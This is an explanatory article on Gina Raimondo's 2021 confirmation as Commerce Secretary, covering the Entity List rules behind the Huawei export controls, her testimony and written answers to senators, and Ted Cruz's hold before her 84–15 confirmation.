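# Gina Raimondo's January 2021 confirmation hearing: Huawei, China and technology controls

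## The Entity List and Huawei before the hearing

On 26 January 2021, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's nominee for Secretary of Commerce, declined to promise the Senate Commerce Committee that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei would stay on the Entity List. The Commerce Department's list names foreign parties that can receive covered American goods, software and technology only under a licence. Republicans objected and one senator held up her nomination, but the Senate confirmed her in March by 84 votes to 15. The exchange, six days into the new administration, became an early test of whether it would keep President Trump's controls on Chinese technology.

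Raimondo was then governor of Rhode Island. The Commerce Department, which she was about to lead, runs the census, the weather service, the patent office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and technical standards, including those for AI. Much of the department's influence over trade with China comes from a smaller office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls and maintains the Entity List. Huawei was the best-known of many Chinese companies on the list. Delaney's South China Morning Post report on the hearing, *Joe Biden's commerce secretary pick backs tariffs and export limits*, also mentions the chip manufacturer SMIC and the drone maker DJI, both of which BIS had added in December 2020. Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, had been on the list since October 2019.

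### How the list works

The most important of the Huawei rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), sets out the standard for listing. The bureau (BIS) can list a foreign company, institute or person when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party has acted, is acting or poses a significant risk of acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. No conviction is needed. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, the current version of the governing section of the export regulations, gives examples of such conduct: supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons contrary to American interests, obstructing an official check on how a buyer uses a product, or behaving in a way that suggests a future breach of the export rules. BIS cannot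 use the section to list an American.

Anyone who wants to send a covered item to a party on the Entity List must first obtain an export licence, even if the item is moving between two foreign countries or within one. Each entry on the list specifies which items need a licence. Huawei's entry covered nearly everything subject to the export regulations, including ordinary commercial products that would need no licence for most other customers. The usual exceptions, which let some controlled goods be shipped without individual approval, mostly do not apply to listed parties.

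A listing is therefore not quite a ban. How close it comes to one depends on how readily officials grant licences, and each entry states how they will judge applications. For Huawei the policy was a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would probably refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. Other entries, or certain products within an entry, get case-by-case review, which leaves the outcome open.

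The End-User Review Committee, not the Secretary of Commerce alone, decides whether to list or delist a company. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of 'Military End User' (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020), published a month before the hearing, sets out the procedure then in force. Any member agency may propose a change, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. Adding a company requires a majority, while removing one or modifying an entry requires a unanimous vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. The two intermediate bodies can decide without unanimity. A listed company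 may also request its own removal in writing, and the same agencies vote on the request.

No Commerce Secretary could remove Huawei from the Entity List alone, because State, Defense or Energy could each block the removal in committee. Commerce could also block it by voting no, but another agency could appeal that vote, and the President would then make the final decision. Under the regulations alone, Raimondo could have promised how her department would vote, but not whether Huawei would stay on the list.

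For Huawei, however, there was also a statute. Senators of both parties had protested in 2019 when Trump considered taking the company off the list, as a February 2021 fact sheet from Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee recalls, and Congress then wrote a condition into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. Mulligan and Linebaugh (2021), in *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a Congressional Research Service report, set out its terms. The Secretary of Commerce may not remove Huawei without certifying to Congress that:

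- Huawei has resolved the charges on which the government based the listing;
- it has resolved any other charges of violating American sanctions;
- regulations sufficiently restrict exports and imports of items that would threaten the security of American telecommunications systems;
- Commerce has reduced Huawei's other threats to national security as far as possible.

The certification goes to the Senate's banking and intelligence committees and the House's foreign affairs and intelligence committees, but not to the Senate Commerce Committee, which questioned Raimondo. Because the law requires the Secretary's own certification, a Secretary who refused to give it could hold up a removal that every other agency wanted. Raimondo could therefore probably have honored a promise to keep Huawei listed, as long as she held the office and Congress didn't change the law.

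The same act required Commerce to report each year on the licences it issued for exports to Huawei, but did not restrict them. A Secretary could keep the company on the list indefinitely and still approve sales to it, so a pledge to keep it listed would not by itself have stopped those sales.

In December 2020, BIS had created the narrower Military End User List, which names parties that the government judges to be military end users. It initially had 102 entries, 57 under China and 45 under Russia. Sellers need a licence to send these parties a specified set of products, rather than everything subject to the regulations, and applications face a presumption of denial. The End-User Review Committee decides which names to list under the same voting rule it uses for the Entity List. The new list mostly made existing restrictions easier to follow. Exporters already had to work out for themselves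 which customers were military, and BIS had received more than 80 requests for guidance. They must still check buyers who are not on the list.

### The Huawei controls, 2019 to 2020

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List, effective 16 May 2019. The main reason it gave was a federal indictment in New York alleging that Huawei had violated US sanctions law, conspired to violate it by providing prohibited financial services to Iran, and obstructed the investigation. BIS included the affiliates because it expected that Huawei would otherwise buy through them. In August 2019 BIS added another 46 affiliates, and one House statement mistakenly gives that month as the date of Huawei's own listing.

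The listing was a serious threat to Huawei, which relied on American chips. Its smaller rival ZTE had reportedly suspended its main operations in 2018 when American export restrictions cut off its supply. But a sudden stop would also have hurt Huawei's customers, some of them American, so within days of the listing BIS issued a temporary general licence, which sellers could use without applying individually. It covered keeping existing networks running, supporting existing Huawei handsets, sharing information about security flaws, and working with Huawei in the bodies that write 5G standards. In an announcement by the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross defended one extension of the licence by saying that carriers in remote parts of the United States needed it to keep serving their customers.

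The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) shows that BIS extended the permission five times, dropping the clause on standards in the first extension. In March 2020 BIS asked the public whether to continue it. Thirteen companies and trade associations wanted to keep it, while twelve individual or anonymous commenters mostly wanted it ended at once. BIS let it expire on 13 August 2020 and made only the provision for security research permanent. A separate rule in June 2020 had already let American companies share some low-level technology with Huawei in standards bodies.

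The Trump administration allowed exceptions to Huawei's listing from the start. Alongside the blanket permission, companies could apply for individual licences. In July 2019, after Trump called for easing the restrictions, Ross said that Huawei would stay on the list but that BIS would license sales that posed no threat to national security, according to FreightWaves' *No clear answer for what's next with Huawei export controls*. Microsoft reportedly received a licence for mass-market software that November, and Intel obtained licences in 2020.

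The larger gap in the controls concerned foreign-made products. American export controls apply to American goods anywhere in the world, but to foreign-made products only in certain cases. The *de minimis* rule covers foreign-made products for Huawei when controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of their value. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Neither rule stopped Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, from designing chips with American software and ordering them from foreign factories equipped with American machinery. *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, a U.S. Department of Commerce announcement of 15 May 2020, gives this practice as the reason for rewriting the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

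BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule twice. The May 2020 version covered chip designs that Huawei or a listed affiliate produced with specified American software or technology. It also covered chips that a foreign factory made from Huawei's designs on specified American equipment, if the seller knew they were going to Huawei. Because the rule depended on who had designed the chip, Huawei could still buy a standard chip designed by another company, even from the same factory.

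The August 2020 version replaced the design test with one based on where the chip would end up. Sellers needed a licence if they knew that a covered foreign-made item would go into, or help to produce or develop, any part, component or equipment that a listed Huawei company made, bought or ordered. They also needed one whenever such a company took part in the transaction, for example as buyer, intermediary or end user. An item could be covered even if the machine used to make it was built outside the United States, as long as that machine was itself the direct product of specified American technology or software.

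Suppose a factory in Taiwan uses such equipment to make a camera chip that a European company designed and sells to any phone maker. A supplier in Malaysia buys a batch to build into camera modules that Huawei has ordered. The chip contains little American content and falls outside the older version of the rule. In July 2020 the sale to the Malaysian supplier needs no American licence, because Huawei did not design the chip. From 17 August the same sale needs one if the seller knows about the Huawei order, even if the seller never deals with Huawei and the chip never passes through the United States. If HiSilicon had designed the chip for delivery to Huawei, the May rule would already have covered it. A transitional clause exempted chips already in production before 17 August if they shipped by 14 September.

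If the chip could support only telecommunications equipment older than 5G, such as 4G, officials would review the licence application case by case; otherwise they would presume denial. One industry association wanted an exemption for chips made with older manufacturing processes, which it considered much less important to security, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused because it preferred to review every transaction. Other companies asked how they could be expected to trace their customers' supply chains so deeply. BIS referred them to its definition of "knowledge" and its guidance on checking customers.

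The August rule also added 38 affiliates, bringing the total to 152 besides Huawei itself. By January 2021, keeping Huawei on the Entity List preserved much more than the May 2019 order. The special rule on foreign-made chips applied to Huawei and its affiliates through a footnote to their entries, so removing the entries would also have lifted that restriction.

### Sales to Huawei and Huawei equipment in American networks

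These export controls restrict what Huawei can obtain from American suppliers and, since 2020, from foreign suppliers that use American technology. They do not restrict imports, prevent Americans from buying Huawei products, or require telephone companies to remove Huawei antennas. People who later argued over Raimondo's answer often confused export controls with restrictions on Huawei products in the United States, partly because "Huawei" had become shorthand in Washington for both.

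The effort to keep Huawei equipment out of American networks relied on other laws and mostly on another agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications. Congress had barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment and from contracting with companies that used it in important parts of their own systems. In November 2019 the FCC stopped carriers from spending its subsidies on Huawei products. A law of March 2020 required the FCC to reimburse carriers for removing equipment they already had, and Congress funded the programme with $1.9 billion that December. The money mattered most to rural carriers, as many as a quarter of which used Huawei equipment, by one trade association's estimate.

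Taking Huawei off the Entity List would have left the subsidy ban and the replacement programme in place, and removing Huawei equipment from American networks would not have affected whether chipmakers could sell to the company. The policies overlapped in one way, because the temporary general licence had allowed American suppliers to help maintain the Huawei networks that the FCC wanted removed.

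Commerce did have one power on the domestic side, under an executive order Trump signed the day the department announced the Huawei listing. The order allowed Commerce to block transactions in communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. The department issued the rules for using that power only in January 2021, Mulligan and Linebaugh explain. The rules provide for a separate review of each transaction, in consultation with other agencies, and name China as a foreign adversary. Raimondo would inherit both this authority and the Entity List, but the two have separate procedures, and a decision under one does not change a company's position under the other.

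## Her testimony on China, Huawei, semiconductors and AI

Senators asked Raimondo about sales to Huawei and about Huawei equipment in American networks, but they spent most of the hearing on other things. It lasted about two and a half hours, and she took part by video from Rhode Island, according to ABC6's *‘There is no better choice’*. Her *Testimony of Governor Gina M. Raimondo, Nominee to be Secretary of Commerce* (2021) began with jobs, entrepreneurs and competitiveness. Much of the questioning was regional, according to the Associated Press report *Secretary of Commerce nominee Gina Raimondo testifies in Senate confirmation hearing* (Freking and Schneider, 2021). Senators from coastal states wanted help for their fisheries, and those from rural states wanted better broadband. Others raised the census, climate change and the damage the pandemic had done to tourism. *CABINET HEARING*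 (2021), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes the session as "relatively tame."

### The exchange with Cruz

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, raised the Entity List in connection with human rights. The Rhode Island news site GoLocalProv's *Raimondo Blasts China for “Anti-Competitive” Behavior, Won’t Commit to Keeping Huawei Sanctions* (2021) transcribes the exchange at length. Cruz recalled leading an effort in 2019 to list companies that helped the Chinese Communist Party monitor the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The Trump administration had since listed several batches of Chinese technology companies, and Cruz asked Raimondo whether she would commit to keeping them there. She replied that she would "continue working with you on that" and agreed that the list was a "powerful tool" for national security.

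Cruz then asked, "Can you commit that Huawei will remain on the list?" Raimondo did not commit to that. She said that once in office she would review the policy, consult Cruz, industry and allied governments, and then decide what was best for "American national and economic security."

Cruz answered that there was "chatter in Washington" about the administration going easy on China and taking companies off the list. He hoped this would not happen because it would be "profoundly contrary" to American security, Fox News (2021) reported. Nextgov's *Republican Senators Question Commerce Nominee’s Commitment to Keep Up Huawei Pressure* (2021) points out that he offered no specific evidence for the chatter. GoLocalProv, however, noted a report from the day before that the administration was still reviewing how to handle Huawei. An open review is weak evidence of a plan to delist anyone, but a firm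 promise from Raimondo would have come before the White House had decided.

The Senate Commerce Committee advertised a live video on its page for the *Nomination Hearing* (2021), but the page no longer offers one, and press transcriptions differ slightly. Fox News quotes Raimondo offering to "commit to working with you" where GoLocalProv has "continue."

Cruz quoted her promise differently in the questions he sent her after the hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Governor Gina Raimondo*. His version ends with "American national security," without the words "and economic," which the press accounts include. He also presented the promise as her answer about the surveillance companies, whereas the reporters attached it to Huawei. The missing words matter a little, because the legal standard for listing a company refers to national security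 and foreign policy, not economic security. Raimondo did not explain what she meant by economic security, but she may have been thinking of American suppliers that would lose sales, or of the harm that Chinese companies do by taking American technology.

### China, 5G and tariffs

Raimondo was much blunter about China in general. According to Freking and Schneider, she told Cruz that the country's actions were "anti-competitive" and "coercive" and held it responsible for "atrocious human rights abuses." She intended to use the Entity List, tariffs and countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies, "to the fullest extent possible," but she was not willing to say which companies would be on the list. She also said that the administration planned to involve the whole government in competing with China, according to BGR Group.

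Raimondo made her firmest statement about Huawei before Cruz asked his question. She promised to use the "full toolkit" to protect American networks from "Chinese interference or any kind of back-door influence" (a back door is a hidden way into a system). Shepardson, who covered the hearing for Reuters, reported that she named Huawei and ZTE in that testimony. BGR Group also reported that she agreed the two companies should have no role in 5G.

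That pledge concerned the equipment American carriers use, but Cruz was asking about sales to Huawei. An official can be strict about the equipment and flexible about the sales without contradiction, as the Trump administration had been. Raimondo's 5G answer sounded tough but therefore left Cruz's question open.

A Commerce Secretary might hesitate to make a general promise to restrict sales because the department both promotes and controls exports to China. In her written answers, Raimondo promised to do both. She told Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, that China posed "both economic and security threats" and that competition with it would "define this century." In the same answer she wrote that the department wanted American manufacturers to export more to China. John Thune of South Dakota asked about the January 2020 trade deal, in which China had agreed to buy an additional $200 billion of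 American products over two years. Raimondo said Commerce would support those sales and work with the US Trade Representative to hold China to its commitments.

She did not commit to a position on tariffs either. Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, was worried about the duties on steel and aluminium that Trump had imposed on national security grounds. Raimondo accused China of dumping cheap metal, but said that the President wanted to "step back" and review trade policy. She did promise Blunt a "swift, fair, and objective" process for companies seeking exemptions. When Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked in writing whether she would continue the tariffs, she replied that the decision was the President's and that Commerce would advise him.

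Democrats got similar answers. Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked whether Raimondo supported the tariffs on imported solar panels. Rosen blamed them for the loss of an estimated 62,000 jobs, and Trump had moved to raise them from 7 February. In *Rosen Transcript Following Hearing on Nomination of Gina Raimondo* (2021), from the senator's office, Raimondo says she will work with Rosen and looks forward to learning more, but she takes no position on the tariffs.

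Her reply on Huawei was fairly typical of her that day. When Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the hearing, asked in writing about the new rules on foreign communications technology, she also offered to review them. She was more definite on other subjects. She told Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that she would not nationalise a 5G network, according to the law firm Wiley's *Key Tech Takeaways from Hearing on Biden’s Nominee for Commerce Secretary* (2021), and she promised to keep politics out of the census. Wicker ended the hearing by telling her that he did not expect her to be governor for much longer.

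### Semiconductors

At the hearing, Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona Democrat, asked about semiconductor supply. Raimondo replied that chip manufacturing was essential to the economy and national security and needed a "whole-of-government approach," in Wiley's summary. She added to this answer in writing.

Senators had until the end of the day to submit further questions, and Raimondo had until the following Monday to answer them. Her replies probably reflect the administration's position more than her own thinking. Department staff evidently helped draft them, since several repeat the same sentences to different senators, and one of Blackburn's questions still contains a note about inserting "input" from ITA, the usual abbreviation for Commerce's International Trade Administration.

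The pandemic had disrupted supply chains and left manufacturers short of chips. Blunt warned that the shortage was slowing American factories and might stop some altogether. Raimondo proposed only to "explore options" with trading partners in the short term. She wanted a more secure supply chain in the long term, with continued help for companies expanding chip production in the United States. When Blackburn asked about carmakers in particular, Raimondo pointed to NIST and two Commerce-backed manufacturing programmes that could encourage domestic production. None of this would have helped car plants short of chips that winter, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

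The longer-term plan already had a basis in law. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress had created a programme to encourage chip manufacturing and called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where government and industry would carry out research and build prototypes. The act authorised this work but did not fund it, and the large sums came only with the CHIPS Act of 2022. Raimondo's answers to Democrats in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record to the Honorable Gina Raimondo* (2021) therefore deal with how to secure the money as much as how to spend it.

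Tammy Duckworth of Illinois asked how Raimondo would carry out the new programme. Raimondo said she would coordinate the work of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation, and work with Congress on appropriations. She also promised to make every effort to prioritise chip research, including through models like the new centre.

Sinema wanted Raimondo to promise that neither politics nor a project's location would decide who received manufacturing grants. Her state, Arizona, had an interest in the grants because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had announced a factory there. Raimondo committed to a "fair, competitive, transparent" process designed to benefit domestic manufacturing, but she did not repeat the point about location.

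Republicans, including Cruz, her chief critic, also wanted more chip factories built in the United States. In a written question, Cruz described the TSMC plant as the country's largest foreign direct investment in more than a decade, put the cost of a new chip factory at upwards of $10 billion, and asked how she would attract more of them. Raimondo called American leadership in semiconductors a "cornerstone" of the economy and national security and promised policies to strengthen domestic supply chains.

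### Export controls and American competitiveness

They were also closer on export controls than the exchange over Huawei suggests. Cruz asked in writing how she would enforce the controls without discouraging investment or hurting American technology companies. He cited critics who thought that controls imposed by the United States alone had strayed far from their national security purpose, and asked whether she worried that the recent expansions might drive innovation offshore and further erode American chip manufacturing and design. Companies that want lighter controls usually raise these concerns, but Cruz had also wanted a fixed promise about Huawei.

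Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, cited KLA, an American maker of equipment for chip factories that was opening a second headquarters in his state and creating more than 600 jobs. He said that export restrictions made it hard for such companies to compete with rivals in South Korea, Japan and Europe. If only the United States bars the sale of a machine that a Japanese company also makes, the Chinese customer can buy the Japanese one, and the American company loses revenue, some of which would have paid for research.

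Raimondo's answers to the two senators add up to a fairly clear approach:

- She would assess how the department gathers advice from industry.
- She would seek to align American controls with those of like-minded countries, so that adversaries could not simply buy elsewhere.
- She would have the department carry out a "full analysis" of any change in the controls before it took effect.
- She would try to protect national security without sacrificing long-term American leadership in technology.

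This approach is hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise about one company, because consulting industry and allies about Huawei would have meant little if Raimondo had already announced the result. The Huawei controls were also a good example of what worried Peters and Cruz. Washington had imposed them on its own, and the August 2020 rule covered foreign factories because they used equipment based on American technology. That gave the factories a reason to look for other equipment. Anyone who took the competitiveness argument seriously would have wanted to review that rule.

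Still, the conflict is smaller than it appears. Raimondo could have promised to oppose Huawei's removal and still reviewed which sales to license. If anything, her pledge to analyse changes in advance favoured the existing rules, because taking Huawei off the list would have been a change. Congress had also made removal difficult. Her principles are a good reason for refusing to freeze every detail of the Huawei controls, but a weaker one for refusing to say that Huawei would stay on the list. The administration's unfinished review probably explains that refusal better.

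### AI and the role of NIST

AI took up little of the hearing. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked about technical standards, the agreed specifications that let different companies' products work together and set out how to test them. Raimondo said NIST had a "huge role to play," according to Wiley's summary. On competition with China, she said the government should defend American workers with tariffs but also go on the offensive by investing in fields such as AI and blockchain, BGR Group reported.

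Blunt noted in a written question that the European Commission was making progress towards regulating AI. He asked whether the United States, as the world's leading producer of the technology, should take part in the global conversation about AI standards, management practices and regulation. Raimondo agreed "unequivocally," but she did not say whether the United States should itself regulate AI or what she thought of the European approach.

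She went further on a framework for trustworthy AI, which the defence act that authorised the chip programmes also required NIST to develop. Blunt compared it to the agency's earlier voluntary frameworks for managing cybersecurity and privacy risks, and Raimondo promised him that she would be a "strong supporter and advocate" of the work. Blackburn asked whether she would support and prioritise it, and how she would encourage allies to use the result. Raimondo replied that she would "support, prioritize, and expand upon" it. Blackburn had not asked her to expand the work, but NIST did later take on more, including the AI Safety Institute. Raimondo did not answer the question about allies, which is odd given how much she relied on them in her answers about export controls.

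Raimondo also discussed AI as a field of research. Peters asked about the proposed Endless Frontier Act, which would have put a lot of money into science and technology. Raimondo replied that basic research laid the groundwork for later commercial uses, and that NIST had a key role in many of the fields the bill covered. She told Sinema that she hoped to expand NIST's existing work on AI, quantum science, advanced communications and the needs of the chip industry.

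In these written answers, she discussed AI and export controls separately. Her replies about controls mention "sensitive" technologies and "dual use" ones, which have both civilian and military applications, but not AI. Her replies about the NIST framework do not mention China.

Blunt also raised an order Trump had signed shortly before leaving office, which sought to let Commerce impose data collection requirements on cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. He feared it would damage the providers' relationships with overseas customers without clearly improving security. Raimondo promised to review the order carefully and work with the affected companies, but did not say whether she would keep it.

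## The dispute over Huawei and the confirmation vote

Like Raimondo, the White House declined to say whether Huawei would stay on the Entity List. On 25 January, the day before her hearing, a reporter asked the press secretary, Jen Psaki, whether the Biden administration would keep the company listed and continue the Trump administration's stricter licensing policy. The reporter said that, just before leaving office, the Trump administration had started revoking licences for sales to Huawei and moving to deny others, even for "innocuous items." Psaki replied that American technology should not help China's military build-up and that there was "an ongoing review of a range of these issues," according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021).

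Psaki took another question about Huawei on 27 January, the day after the hearing. A reporter said that Raimondo had "declined to blacklist Huawei technology in the U.S." and asked whether the administration was caving in to China. The question confused the Entity List with a ban on Huawei equipment, though the reporter did not name the list. Psaki answered only about equipment. She called telecommunications equipment from "untrusted vendors, including Huawei," a threat to security, and promised to keep it out of American networks and help allies secure theirs (White House, 2021).

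### The calls for a hold

Michael McCaul of Texas, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected the same day and asked senators to place a hold on Raimondo's nomination until the administration made its intentions clear. A hold is a senator's notice of objection, which delays a nomination by denying it the unanimous consent needed for a quick vote. McCaul could not place one himself because the House plays no part in confirmations (Mason, Bose and Alper, 2021).

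McCaul noticed that Psaki had not said whether Huawei would stay on the Entity List. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Calls for Hold on Raimondo Confirmation*, he said that telling people not to use Huawei and keeping it on the list were "two very different things." His staff described the briefings less carefully. They wrote that Psaki had declined to answer twice "when directly asked," although only the first reporter had asked directly. In a later statement, they placed both briefings after the hearing. But Psaki's first refusal came before Raimondo's, so the nominee was keeping to a position the White House had already taken.

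Three Republican senators, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, Ben Sasse of Nebraska and Marco Rubio of Florida, wrote to Raimondo on 29 January to object to her suggestion that the whole approach to technological competition was open to review. Nextgov reported that they thought a review of Huawei would be useful only if it led to tighter restrictions. They also warned that Commerce nominees who did not take a clear position "may face substantial opposition from Congress." At a White House briefing the same day, Psaki was asked whether Trump's trade deal with China was still in effect. She said that everything the last administration had put in place on national security was "under review."

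The senators wanted a written answer to one question, quoted by Florida Daily: did Raimondo "foresee any scenario" in which she would remove Huawei, its subsidiaries or its spin-offs from the Entity List, expand the related general licences, or relax the Foreign Direct Product Rule in relation to 5G technology?

The senators' question was better than the one Cruz had asked at the hearing, because it covered general licences and the rule on foreign-made chips, which the defence act for fiscal year 2020 did not protect. But the words "any scenario" made it hard to answer with a simple "no", since the act describes the conditions under which a Secretary could remove the company. The senators also left out individual licences, which the reporter had raised on 25 January.

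Before the committee voted, 20 other House Republicans joined McCaul's call for a hold. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, House Republicans Call for Hold on Raimondo Confirmation*, they urged senators who had previously wanted Huawei kept on the list to "stick to their principles." They attached quotations from nine senators, including the Democrats Chuck Schumer, Ron Wyden, Amy Klobuchar and Mark Warner. Some of the quotations fit the purpose poorly. Mitt Romney's was about Huawei's access to American telecommunications infrastructure. Cruz's remark about "chatter" came from Raimondo's hearing, although the accompanying fact sheet lists it among statements from 2019.

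The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Fact Sheet* (2021) also called for delaying the vote until Raimondo committed to an Under Secretary for BIS with national security credentials and expertise on the Chinese Communist Party. It described Huawei's listing as a "threshold question" that would show how the department would handle harder cases.

The demand about BIS was arguably more important than the one about Huawei. A firm promise on Huawei would have settled only that company's listing, but the Under Secretary runs the bureau, so the choice of Under Secretary would affect every company on the list. The President nominates the Under Secretary and the Senate confirms the nominee, so Raimondo could offer little more than to recommend someone with the right background.

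### The written answers

Raimondo's written answers came out on 3 February, according to Providence Business News. Cruz had called her oral reply "troubling" and asked the question again in separate parts. His altered version of her reply made her sound more evasive about the surveillance companies than the press reports did, but she had not promised to keep them listed.

The document published by the Senate Commerce Committee contains several questions about keeping companies on the list. Her answers fall into a few standard forms:

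| What the senators asked | What Raimondo answered |
|---|---|
| Will Huawei stay on the Entity List? (Cruz and Ron Johnson) | Untrusted equipment is a threat, and concern about Huawei's conduct is justified. She does not mention the Entity List. |
| Will companies listed over abuses against the Uighurs stay on it? (Cruz) | She will review how BIS can use its powers to protect human rights. Any removals will follow the regulations. |
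| Will Huawei and six other named companies stay on the lists? Which listed companies are not threats, and which might she remove? (Cruz) | She currently has no reason to think that listed companies should not be there. She expects a briefing and will not hesitate to use the lists. |
| Will the drone maker DJI stay on the Entity List? (Rick Scott) | The same, without the promise not to hesitate. |

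Raimondo gave Cruz and Johnson the same answer to the direct question about Huawei. It begins with Psaki's statement of 27 January, almost word for word. It omits the phrase "including Huawei", but this matters little because the answer opens with "With respect to Huawei, let me be clear." Raimondo commits the administration to keeping equipment from untrusted vendors out of American networks, but she doesn't answer the question, which was about American exports.

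Raimondo wrote that Huawei's ties to the Chinese military, human rights abuses and theft of intellectual property had "rightly" led to concern, regulation and legislation. She endorsed the Trump-era measures in general terms but did not say which she would keep. She also wrote that she supported the restrictions on Huawei in the defence act for fiscal year 2020. Those include a ban on removing Huawei "or any of its affiliates" from the Entity List without the Commerce Secretary's certification, according to the text quoted by Inside Defense.

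That was the nearest Raimondo came to the promise Cruz wanted. One of the act's conditions for removing Huawei from the list is that the company has resolved the charges that led to its listing. Mulligan and Linebaugh describe a continuing prosecution on those charges, so she could not have certified in the winter of 2021 that the condition was met. Her support for the act therefore implied that Huawei would stay listed for some time. But it committed her to little beyond obeying a law that already bound her, and she remained free to license sales, relax the chip rule, or remove Huawei if the conditions were satisfied.

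She also changed whom she would consult. At the hearing she had named Cruz, industry and allies. In writing she promised that policy on Huawei would reflect the concerns and judgements of the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of the FBI. She no longer mentioned industry in her answer on Huawei, and she mentioned allies only in connection with network equipment. This was an improvement for senators who worried that chip companies would persuade her to ease the controls, although she still had not told them what she would decide.

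The better-known sentence appears in her answers about groups of companies and about DJI, where Raimondo wrote that she "currently" had "no reason to believe that entities on those lists should not be there." It covers Huawei, because one of Cruz's group questions named the company along with ZTE, SMIC, Hikvision and three aviation companies. But the sentence describes what she knew at the time, and she added that she looked forward to a briefing. If the briefing had given her a reason to remove a company, she could have supported doing so without breaking her word.

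The sentence is still some evidence of Raimondo's intentions. Cruz had asked her to name any listed company that she did not consider a threat or would consider removing, and she named none. When she discussed the review process in these answers, she also wrote about adding companies, and she promised not to hesitate to encourage the use of both lists. An official preparing to delist Huawei would have had little reason to write this. Only her answer about the Uighurs mentions removals, and there she promises to follow the regulations, which she would have had to do anyway.

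A Bloomberg report, republished by the South African site TechCentral, was headlined "Biden commerce pick sees no reason to pull Huawei from blacklist." The headline fairly summarizes Raimondo's view that day, but a reader could easily take it for a decision to keep Huawei listed because it omits "currently" and the briefing. The report quotes both, but does not mention that she had given a different answer when two senators asked about Huawei alone. She did not say specifically in any of the written answers that Huawei belonged on the Entity List.

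Raimondo avoided other absolute promises too. When Cruz asked her to deny every licence for technology that would advance China's civil nuclear industry, she offered "rigorous implementation of the existing framework" and said the department would use licence denials and the Entity List where there was evidence of wrongdoing.

### The committee vote and Cruz's hold

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the nomination by 21 votes to 3 on 3 February. Cruz, Scott and Marsha Blackburn voted against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate panel advances Biden commerce nominee despite GOP anxiety about Huawei blacklist*. Cruz wrote on Twitter that he had opposed Raimondo over "ethics issues" and her "soft stance on China." His written questions had included several about her former investment firm, so Huawei was not his only stated objection, but it was the one he linked to his next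 step.

The next day Cruz placed a hold. He wrote that he would lift it when the administration committed to keeping "the massive Chinese Communist Party spy operation Huawei" on the Entity List, as quoted in The Hill's *Cruz blocks vote on Biden Commerce secretary nominee over Huawei concerns* (2021). It made sense to address the condition to the administration and not just to Raimondo, since Psaki had also refused to commit and the President had the final say in disputes over the list.

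Cruz's hold could use up Democrats' time on the Senate floor, but it could not defeat Raimondo unless he won over many more senators. A hold is an informal practice that the majority leader may ignore at the risk of a filibuster, Providence Business News explained. A simple majority of senators can end a filibuster of a nomination by voting for cloture, which limits further debate.

The Senate voted to limit debate before the final vote on 2 March. The Congressional Record (2021) notes just before that final vote that "all postcloture time has expired." Once that time ran out, Cruz's objection could no longer delay the vote. He had not received the commitment he asked for. McCaul (2021), in *Raimondo has won confirmation*, complained that the hold "was limited" and that Raimondo had taken office without a clear promise on Huawei.

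Nearly four weeks passed between Cruz's hold and the vote, partly because the Senate held Trump's second impeachment trial in February.

### The floor speech and the final vote

On the day of the vote, Cruz told the Senate that China was the greatest long-term geopolitical threat to the United States and that Huawei was an espionage agency of the Chinese Communist Party. He said Raimondo had refused to commit at the hearing and again when he gave her "a second chance" in writing. This was accurate, but he did not mention that she had written that she had no reason to think the listed companies should not be there, or that she supported the law restricting Huawei's removal.

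Cruz then made the much larger claim that the administration had been "keen on lifting the restrictions on Huawei since the very first week" and that its nominations formed part of a "systematic decision to embrace Communist China." Psaki's briefings do not support this. In that first week she had said that the restrictions were under review and that American technology must not contribute to China's military build-up. Cruz had reason to call this noncommittal, but he treated the administration's refusal to rule out lifting the restrictions as a wish to lift them.

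Cruz also feared that the administration would "lighten up" on pressing allies to reject Huawei. Britain had planned to let the company supply part of its telecommunications infrastructure but changed its mind under American pressure. Psaki and Raimondo had given their strongest answers on network equipment. Both had clearly promised that the United States would work with its allies to secure their networks and invest in trusted alternatives, but neither had made a clear promise about the Entity List.

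The Senate confirmed Raimondo by 84 votes to 15. Republicans cast all the votes against her, but 34 Republicans voted for her. Cotton, Sasse and Rubio, who had signed the letter of 29 January, voted no, as did Cruz and Scott. Blackburn was absent. Roger Wicker, who had chaired the hearing, voted yes. So did Johnson, who had received exactly the same answer on Huawei as Cruz.

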